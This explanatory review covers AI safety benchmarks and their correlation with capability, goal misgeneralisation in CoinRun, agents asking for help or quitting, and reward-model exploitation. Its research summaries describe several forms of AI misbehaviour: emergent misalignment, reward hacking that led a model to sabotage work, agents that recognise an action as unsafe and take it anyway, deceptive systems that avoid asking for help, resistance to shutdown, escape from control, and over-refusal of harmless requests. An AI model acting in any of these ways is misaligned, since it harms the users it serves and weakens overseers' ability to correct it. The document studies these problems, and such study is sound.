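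Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar split in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU when the metric averaged success on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only success on safe ones. A researcher could therefore make R-Judge look like a measure of general capability, or of something else, by choosing the metric. R-Judge's headline metric also gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, so a program that labels everything unsafe scores 0.69 and beats five of the 21 models, even though all 21 can tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

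### Effective robustness, an earlier answer

Researchers in image recognition had already faced this problem. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare two models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on unfamiliar ones, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the unfamiliar images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Crediting the second model with robustness would count its accuracy on ordinary images twice.

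Their solution was to work out how well a model *should* do on the unfamiliar images, given its ordinary accuracy, and then see whether it does better. If acc₁ is a model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar images and β gives the expected accuracy, its effective robustness is

acc₂ − β(acc₁)

For example, a typical model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet gets about 63% on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to match the original test. If a new training method produces a model with 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNetV2, the model's effective robustness is 3 points, the difference between 66% and the expected 63%.

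To find β, researchers plot standard models' two accuracies against each other and fit a line. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains, they first convert each accuracy *x* to ln(*x*) − ln(1 − *x*), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%. On this scale, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

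Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models, 86 of them with some technique meant to improve robustness. Most of the techniques produced no effective robustness to natural changes in the images. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One such model gained 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, while another, trained on 300 million images, had slightly negative effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of the training set leaves effective robustness unchanged.

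A model can also have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Models trained to resist small malicious changes did 6.7 points better than expected on slightly different frames of the same video. But the training had also lowered their ordinary accuracy, which lowered the score expected of them. For one common design, the trained models were 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than models without the training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ from adding a technique to a model. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

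The method depends on a stable linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), this relation broke down when image models memorised mislabelled training examples, but held when training stopped before that happened. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models, removing the effect of performance on familiar data before comparing models' scores on two unfamiliar datasets.

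Effective robustness also shows why a technique can improve safety even when the capability correlation is high. Suppose accuracy on unfamiliar images rises steadily with ordinary accuracy, and a new technique adds 5 points on unfamiliar images to models of every size. The correlation is 100% among both the old models and the new ones, but comparing models with the same ordinary accuracy would reveal a clear gain in robustness. ImageNet-A's 97.9% correlation therefore shows that raw scores are a poor way to judge research on such images, not that the research is capability research.

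Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can correct for capability but doubt that enough of them will. They point out that early work on robustness to corrupted images made such corrections and that later work gradually stopped. They prefer benchmarks with the correction built in, as it is in RMS calibration error.

### Results from newer models

The 26 chat models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for newer models. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on current models, but two studies from 2026 come close.

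Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often resembled rankings on capability benchmarks more than rankings on other benchmarks of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability was strongly negative. The main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, which suggests that the problem Ren and colleagues described was not limited to one generation of models.

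They also found that a test's format can produce a correlation. Sharing a format predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. For example, one multiple-choice test of refusals ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. Some of the correlation between safety and capability scores may therefore reflect models' skill at a particular question format.

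Wang and colleagues studied AI agents and jailbreaks, measuring capability by MMLU and a graduate-level science test. Jailbreak resistance correlated with capability at 0.08 across 21 models and at 0.34 across an expanded set of 41. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations on all three of their jailbreak tests. The prompts and models differed too much for these results to show a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the sign of the correlation stays fixed.

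Small samples make such reversals likely. In the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that refused or failed more harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising safe behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Recognising danger and avoiding it may also relate to capability in different ways. In the 2024 data, scores on a test of moral knowledge had a correlation of 82.2% with capability, but more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (capability had a correlation of −66.8% with avoiding this). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, reports that agents on several benchmarks recognised an action as unsafe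 and took it anyway. It also mentions preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own.

### Should safety researchers leave to scale what scale improves?

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property is positively correlated with capability, it will probably improve as models become more capable, so safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that will persist or get worse. They base this on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is that methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake those that don't.

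The advice is sensible when scores are rising quickly towards the level people need, but a rank correlation doesn't show how quickly they are rising. Suppose five successive models, each more capable than the last, catch 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of unfamiliar inputs. The rank correlation with capability is 100%, but at this pace reaching 99% would take 45 more generations. When Ren and colleagues judge the risk of safetywashing, they consider how steeply scores rise, and the same check should apply to their advice. Even fast improvement may come too late if developers release dangerous systems first.

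A correlation across models also doesn't show that capability caused the improvement in safety. Companies that can afford more computing power can also afford more safety staff, so the most capable models may be safer because more people worked on their safety. If those people concluded from the correlation that their work wasn't needed, the improvement might stop. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say a widely adopted technique can make robustness correlate with capability. They think researchers can then move on, but someone still has to keep applying the technique.

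Refusal training causes the same problem for jailbreak scores. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which developers haven't yet trained to be assistants. Among these, the correlations between capability and resistance to jailbreaks ranged from −61.5% to −79.2%, far stronger than the −28.4% to −42.8% among chat models. This is probably because more capable base models are better at carrying out harmful requests, and developers then train chat models to refuse with varying thoroughness. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for over half of the remaining differences in models' jailbreak rankings, although they warn that this doesn't establish a cause.

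A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues say explicitly. Random safety scores would have a correlation close to zero and would still be useless. In a less extreme example from Desai and colleagues, models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. A high refusal score may therefore mean only that a model is cautious about everything.

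Capability gains can also make a model more dangerous overall, even as they improve individual safety scores and reduce accidental errors. *Safetywashing* includes tests of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Models score higher on these tests for knowing less, and the scores correlated negatively with capability (−81% to −88%). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that one might judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

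The correlations are most useful as evidence about whether a safety property would improve without outside help, and are only weak evidence about whether safety depends on that property. A university group might reasonably leave a property to industry because it has improved with every new model, but a regulator would have no reason to stop requiring it before release.

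## Generalisation to situations unlike the training data

Developers normally test an AI system before release and hold it back if it misbehaves, so if a released system does harm, something has probably changed between testing and use. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* builds a research agenda on this argument. It holds that many safety failures are failures under distribution shift, which would make out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation central to safety.

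Several real failures involved situations unlike the training data. US investigators concluded that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it couldn't identify someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Face classifiers trained mostly on pictures of white people did badly on other faces, while classifiers of the same design did better when trained on a racially balanced set. Plaut also counts jailbreaks as failures of this kind, because refusal training only works if it carries over to prompts that attackers invent later.

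### How far the argument reaches

Plaut accepts two exceptions to the premise that the system behaved acceptably in training. A developer may have seen a fault and released the system anyway, or the fault may have been too rare to show up. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing it. If the released system is then used a million times a day, the mistake happens about ten times a day, even though the situations are no different from those in the test.

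Attributing an accident to a change in circumstances is also less justified than it looks. Any two situations differ somehow, so people who look for a difference after an accident will always find one. That difference explains the accident only if it made the system behave differently, which investigators can sometimes check by changing only that feature and running the system again.

Plaut also sets aside harm that arises between agents that are each safe on their own. Two delivery robots that always give way to others might meet in a doorway and block it indefinitely. He also thinks the technical problems behind privacy are largely unrelated to distribution shift. He offers his argument as one useful way to look at safety and doesn't claim that it covers everything.

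Plaut also treats misalignment as a problem of generalisation. Nobody can observe a system's goal directly, and a system with a bad goal may behave well while people are watching. He therefore asks whether good behaviour carries over to other situations. A system that behaves well under supervision and badly once supervision ends has failed to generalise across that change. He still finds it useful to talk about goals, because trying to be safe and failing is different from not trying.

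Researchers can test for this kind of failure in most situations, but not in the most dangerous ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out that developers can't safely check whether an AI would turn down a real opportunity to escape human control, because an AI that took it could cause the disaster they are testing for. They have to extrapolate from safer tests. *Understanding and controlling LLM generalization* argues that researchers should therefore find out which behaviour a language model learns by default when several would do equally well in training. Some kinds of misalignment are hard to remove by rewarding good behaviour, so it would help if models tended towards harmless behaviour by default.

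### What the training data leave open

Even a perfect learner can't always generalise correctly. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that only ever held mugs and ingredients. When deployed, it finds a vase on the counter. The robot's training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

A robot built on a language model would have an advantage here because it would have learned from text that people generally dislike broken vases. But that is extra information, and it won't settle every case. For example, the owner may have put the vase out to be smashed for a mosaic. Adding vases to the training data would solve the problem for vases but not for the next unexpected object, and some things a robot will encounter don't exist yet when it is trained.

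Plaut thinks that having people watch the robot constantly becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and a person may react too slowly to stop a bad action. A second AI system watching the robot might misgeneralise too. He proposes that the robot should recognise when it is in an unfamiliar or uncertain situation, ask for help, and do something harmless until help comes. On this view, a robot that generalises better would ask for help less often, but would still sometimes need to.

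### CoinRun and the wrong goal

A system can fail in a new situation by becoming incompetent or by competently pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent system can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

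Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand wall, and by the end of training such an agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the wall. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

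To define the failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a level. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal *R*, and the other is that it is following an arbitrary rule. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ*ᴿ* *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*)

where η(*R*) is how probable each goal was before anyone saw the path. They calculate the probability under the second explanation in the same way, summing over rules instead of goals. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent scores badly in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. They carried out the full calculation only in a simple grid world.

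More varied training reduced the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. More variation was needed in Maze, a game in which a mouse looks for cheese. A mouse that had always found the cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere, and it kept relying on location until the cheese was placed across quite a large area in training.

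In another version of Maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Neither choice is obviously correct, because the designers might have wanted either and, as with the vase, the agent couldn't learn which from the training data.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent can learn to go for the coin if it keeps learning on the changed levels, even without being told its score there. The agent can learn from these levels that the coin and the wall are separate things, but it needs a further assumption to choose between them, and that assumption may be wrong in another game.

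Researchers designed all these games to produce the failure, so the results show that it can happen but not how often. Unlike most developers, they also knew what to vary, because they knew that the coin and the wall were the two goals to separate.

### Soares's argument that capabilities generalise further than alignment

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something similar to happen with highly capable AI. He predicts that a system will at some point begin to work very well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not generalise as its abilities do. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

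He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so abilities converge on a common core that works almost everywhere. That core can serve nearly any goal, and nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards the ones people want. Most goals also give a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, which works against any training to accept shutdown.

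Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them a liking for food and sex. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

If Soares is right, some OOD research could widen the gap between what systems can do and what people can trust them to do. In CoinRun, a method that made the agent better at crossing unfamiliar terrain would get it to the wall more reliably without helping it get the coin. Helping an agent work out the intended goal, or notice that it doesn't know the goal, wouldn't widen the gap. Soares's argument is therefore a reason to judge OOD projects by what they help to generalise rather than to avoid the whole field.

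Soares discusses several objections. One is that large organisations such as governments will have slightly weaker AI first and use it to stop any single system from taking over. He replies that humans outdid other animals abruptly, for example in how fast and how high they can travel. Others object that natural selection is a crude optimiser, or that humans owe their advantage to culture. Soares accepts that people can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which evolution couldn't do, but he doubts that current proposals are good enough.

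The CoinRun results give the critics some support, since changing a few levels was enough to separate two goals, but this required knowing which goals to separate. The analogy also provides little evidence about how probable the sharp left turn is, because it is a single case and developers choose training examples for a purpose.

Another objection is that his view can't be proved wrong. Soares doesn't count a language model's correct answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects a system to give such answers before its alignment fails. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or systems that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. This makes his prediction hard to use as a guide to current research, since most of the evidence that would test it comes late.

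### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Language models provide evidence that alignment can generalise widely, for better or worse. In work that UK AISI cites in its research agenda, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to produce it.

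Researchers at OpenAI later linked the effect to patterns in the model corresponding to a "toxic" character, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chats but not when the model acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as varied coin positions did in CoinRun.

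These results are mixed evidence for Soares's view. A model's character can evidently generalise well beyond the examples that produced it, so good behaviour might too. But developers may not notice which character the model is learning from their examples, and the Anthropic model passed tests in one setting while remaining misaligned in another. None of the models had the kind of sudden gain in ability that Soares worries about.

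### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

If systems can't always generalise correctly, the next best thing is for them to notice when they might be wrong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this in CoinRun. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one agent on levels with the coin at the wall and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could ask the expert what to do at any step.

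Some versions of the agent asked for help when they were unsure which action to take. Others asked when an anomaly detector found unusual features in the picture of the level or in the agent's internal representation of it. All of them did better than an agent without help. But the agents that relied on uncertainty mostly asked after they had reached the wall, where there was no coin, and rarely when they passed the coin on the way. They did worse than an agent that asked at random with a fixed probability at each step, and the agents with anomaly detectors did only about as well as the random one.

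Trinh and colleagues then trained a controller on the changed levels themselves to decide when the expert should take over. A controller given the picture handed control to the expert in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and in none without it. One given only the agent's internal state did so in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They concluded that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector relying on it could have detected that the coin had moved.

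This conclusion may be too strong for other CoinRun agents. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had only seen coins at the wall collected moved coins somewhat more often than they would have if the coins had been invisible, so the coin must have had some influence on them.

In a follow-up that Plaut describes (Czempin and colleagues, 2026), the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. One of the two best methods was again to ask with a fixed probability *q* at each step. This works as a timer, because the chance of having asked by step *t* is

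1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵗ*

If *q*, the probability of asking at each step, is 1%, the chance that the agent has asked at least once is 39% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. An agent that finds the coin quickly will probably never ask, while one that has stood at the wall for a long time almost certainly will. The other successful method was to ask when even the agent's preferred action had a low probability. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut's team also tested Maze and again found that, in general, a simple rule works better than sophisticated detection.

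Plaut points out that the timer is useful only because standing at the wall is harmless. If touching the wall had killed the agent, help would have come too late. He suspects the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually design them for.

Language models may be easier to make cautious. Plaut and his colleagues gave 15 of them multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The probability that a chat model assigned to its chosen answer did not reliably match how often it was right, but it tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. It distinguished correct from wrong answers better in more capable models, so a low probability should become a better warning of error as models improve, without much help from safety researchers.

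*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports success with a different signal, the error of a small network trained to predict a fixed network's output. A large error suggests that the input is unlike those the small network was trained on. Researchers originally used these errors to encourage agents to explore unfamiliar situations, but the errors can also help steer a language model away from unfamiliar answers. CoinRun therefore shows only that standard detectors can miss an important change.

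### What asking for help can guarantee

With strong enough assumptions, it is possible to prove that asking for help works. In the model used by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an agent faces a series of *T* situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. If μ*ₜ* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all *T* steps is

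μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ*ᴛ*

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus its own. The agent also has to be able to learn from similar cases. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in another adds at most a constant times the distance between the two in risk.

Even with this assumption, any agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps can face an environment where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. For example, an agent might face 10,000 types of situation, where learning what to do in one type doesn't help in the others, and ask about 1,000 of them. It has to guess in the rest and gets about half of them wrong. If a wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average, the agent's chance of getting through a million steps without one is about 1 in 77,000.

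The positive result also assumes that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are not catastrophic. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. It asks for help occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. As *T* grows, both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero.

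They may approach zero very slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on regret shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the bound on the share of requests as *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, these factors after a million steps are:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Factor for regret | Factor for share of steps with a request |
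|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

These bounds guarantee little in complicated situations, although a real agent could do much better. The proof also requires the agent to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which the CoinRun detectors failed to do usefully. The mentor has to be reliable too, and Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

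In a later theorem by Liaw and Plaut (2026), the agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, instead of a mentor. It gradually tries less familiar situations, which works only if danger increases gradually with unfamiliarity. That condition doesn't hold for a robot near the edge of a roof, because one small step can make it fall off.

### Letting agents quit

Quitting is easier to test on current systems. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users meant no harm, but their instructions left out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to give "Alice Smith" delivery access without saying which Alice Smith.

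Each model did the tasks with ordinary instructions, with a note that it could quit, and with a longer prompt saying it must quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The short note raised the safety score by 0.17 on average. The longer prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

| Model | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
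|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. The average loss in helpfulness is so small partly because several models hardly used the option to quit.

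Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks and remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues think agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, which is plausible because the model had scored only 1.05 for helpfulness without the prompt. But the simulator was designed to make failure likely, and an agent that quits this readily might be far less useful on ordinary tasks, which carry less risk. The experiment also can't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of telling a model to be careful. Plaut plans a comparison that would separate them.

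Anyone can add the prompt to an existing agent with almost no effort, but companies have a commercial reason to prefer agents that finish their tasks. Plaut expects pressure to deploy agents without enough supervision, which is partly why he also studies caution without a mentor.

A system that wants to deceive its supervisors can choose not to ask for help or quit. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably do this. He wants to build asking for help into training, not use it to catch misaligned agents, so that the agent remains uncertain about its true objective and has a reason to find out more. Such training could help prevent deception, but it offers little protection against a system that is already deceptive.

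### A million operations without a disaster

The more often people use a system, the more reliable it has to be. In Critch's example of a million operations, each one must be 99.99994% safe, which allows roughly six disasters per ten million operations. This figure assumes that the operations are independent.

The chance of a long run without disaster depends heavily on whether operations are independent. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that causes a disaster once in 1,000 operations, and a 90% chance of being perfectly safe. Beforehand, each operation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster. If operations were independent, a million safe ones would be practically impossible, but the actual chance is about 90%. Multiplying each operation's probability of being safe is still valid for dependent operations if each probability is conditional on all earlier operations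 having been safe, which is how Plaut and colleagues define theirs.

Testing can't easily establish such a low failure rate. After 1,000 operations without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above six in ten million with the same confidence would take about five million operations without a disaster, and these would provide little evidence about conditions that had since changed.

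Average accuracy on unfamiliar data is therefore a poor measure of progress towards this kind of safety. An improvement from 75% to 78% is a real gain, but we can infer almost nothing from it about events that happen less than once in a million operations. Methods that limit average error have the same limitation. UK AISI notes that continuing to train a system while it is in use can keep its average error low but still allow individual mistakes, and asks whether similar methods could check proposed actions before the system carries them out.

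Detecting unfamiliar operations could make the target easier to reach. Suppose that 1,000 of the million operations are unfamiliar, that 1% of those would end in disaster, and that familiar operations are safe. Without a detector, we should expect ten disasters. For a 55% chance of none, a detector that hands cases to a reliable person has to catch about 94% of the disastrous operations. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar operations, that person has to deal with about 11,000 cases, which is a lot of work but much less than checking a million.

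A 94% detection rate seems far easier to achieve than 99.99994% reliability, but it has to hold for the dangerous cases specifically. The CoinRun detectors could flag many unusual moments and still miss the coin.

Critch is probably right that companies will pay for the reliability that customers notice. But a product that fails once in 10,000 uses may sell very well, even though we should expect it to fail 100 times in a million uses. Outside researchers can therefore contribute most by studying rare, catastrophic failures and systems that stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

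## Resistance to inputs designed to cause failure

A system that fails once in a million uses may run for a long time without an accident if its failures are random. But someone who finds an input that triggers a failure can cause it whenever they like. Adversarial robustness therefore concerns a system's worst behavior on any input an attacker could choose, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

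Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define this formally. Let *f*(*x*) be a model's output on an input *x*, let *C*(*x*) be the altered versions of *x* that an attacker may use, and let *d* measure how far apart two outputs are. The worst change an attacker can cause is

δ*(*x*) = maximum of *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x̃*)) over all *x̃* in *C*(*x*)

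Calculating a model's worst-case performance exactly is usually impractical. Testing an attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the result, and a mathematical proof can show that it is no worse than some limit. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for large language models, so most published figures measure performance only under the attacks the testers tried.

Researchers give two reasons for wanting adversarial robustness. The more familiar one is preventing misuse, since a jailbreak can make a helpful model assist a user in causing harm. The other is that alignment depends on robustness even if every user is honest, because the training process can exploit a model's weaknesses as an attacker would. One can accept either reason without the other. Preventing misuse requires robustness in the released model and its safeguards, while the alignment argument mostly concerns the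 models that developers use to train and check other models.

### Training as an attacker

FAR AI, a non-profit research group, made the alignment argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most alignment proposals rely on a helper, a second AI system that trains or checks the main one. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The argument has three steps:

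1. The reward model gives high scores to some bad outputs, because every neural network doing a non-trivial task has exploitable errors.
2. Training pushes the main system towards whatever scores highly, whether or not the output deserves it.
3. The harder training searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find these errors and reinforce the bad outputs.

The main system can find such errors without being clever or wanting to deceive anyone. FAR AI points out that the algorithms that find them are often much simpler than the networks they fool, and that reward models for language models have given high scores to gibberish.

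Even a very accurate reward model can fail in this way. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers to a question. The reward model correctly gives 899 ordinary answers a score of 5 and 100 good answers a score of 8, but it gives one worthless answer a 20 instead of a 0. Its average error is only 0.02 points. If a developer samples answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping the worthless answer is 1% with 10 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

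FAR AI rated several alignment methods by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have. These ratings are subjective:

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people judge AI, as in debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
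| Learning from the combined answers of many copies of a model | High | Low | Medium |
| Testing or inspecting the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is strongest when the system is trained to raise the score the helper gives it. A helper that only inspects the finished system is safer, but if an expensive model fails one check, its developers will probably adjust its training and try again rather than abandon it. If a check misses 5% of bad systems and a developer submits 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the results are independent.

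### Does the reward model have to be robust?

Critics of this argument reply that the reward model needs to be accurate only on the outputs that the main system currently produces. A strange output that the reward model would overrate doesn't matter if the main system never produces it during training. Developers can keep training away from such outputs by penalising the main system for diverging from the starting model. They can also keep collecting human ratings of its new outputs and use them to correct the reward model's errors as they appear.

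With the penalty, training tries to maximise

average score − β × Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*))

where *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, *p*(*y*) is the probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically. If training succeeds completely, each answer's probability is proportional to *p*₀(*y*) × e^(score ÷ β). In the example with 1,000 answers, this gives:

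| Strength of penalty | Chance of a good answer | Chance of the worthless answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.1% |
| β = 5 | 16.5% | 1.8% |
| β = 3 | 20.6% | 11.2% |
| β = 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A strong penalty keeps the worthless answer rare, but it also limits how much the model improves. New feedback removes much of this tradeoff. At β = 3, raters who look at 100 answers will almost certainly see the worthless one. Once they correct its score to 0, the developer can lower β to 1, and the model will give a good answer 69% of the time. The final system is much better than the original, even though the reward model was never robust.

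The reply therefore holds when raters can recognise bad outputs and correct them before training goes much further, and when those outputs do little harm in the meantime. These conditions are met fairly well for a chatbot's answers to everyday questions. Critics add that a main system that exploits its reward model usually becomes useless rather than dangerous, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem.

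Human feedback works less well for systems that have to do much more than people can. Such systems may need far more training than it takes to bring out abilities a model already has, and collecting fresh human ratings throughout would be expensive. Raters may also be fooled. FAR AI mentions a system that learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't, and feedback can't correct an error that the rater shares. Feedback also comes too late if a single bad output causes a catastrophe.

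How well corrections generalise also matters. If one correction fixes a thousand similar errors, the process may take little work, but if raters have to see nearly every error, the developer might as well do without the reward model. Critics expect larger models to learn more from each correction, as they have so far. Supporters of FAR AI's argument worry that once training has rewarded deception, it may teach the system to hide the deception better rather than stop. Neither side has measured this for systems beyond human ability, so the argument shows that reward models are a weak point in some alignment methods, but not that alignment in general requires robust ones.

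*The Hammer and the Nuke*, a post on a personal blog, argues that only some kinds of robustness would help alignment. An ordinary defence prepares a system for an attacker who lowers its reward, but an AI that tampers with its own reward signal raises it. A system prepared for the worst could therefore still exploit such tampering. The post recommends systems that act the same whatever happens to the reward signal, and expects methods that can prove a system's outputs stable to be more useful for this than training on attacks. The distinction is sound, but existing proofs usually cover small changes to an input, which is much weaker than proving that a system would act the same whatever happened to its reward signal. The post also accepts that nobody knows how to specify which parts of the physical world make up that signal.

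### Alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable parts

In 2023, researchers at FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that this would happen only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. They set a low bar, counting robustness as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Because they doubt it will be solved in time, they prefer fault-tolerant alignment, meaning alignment methods that still work when some components are vulnerable. They compare this to computer security, where engineers fix flaws in programs but also limit what each program can do, so that an undiscovered flaw causes less damage.

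Developers can isolate the tools that inspect the main system by not letting it query them and by not using their results in training. They can also use several different kinds of tools. If three checks each miss 10% of bad systems and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad systems get past all three, but if the checks share a blind spot, as many as 10% could. Inputs that fool one model often fool others too, so several tests of the same kind would add little.

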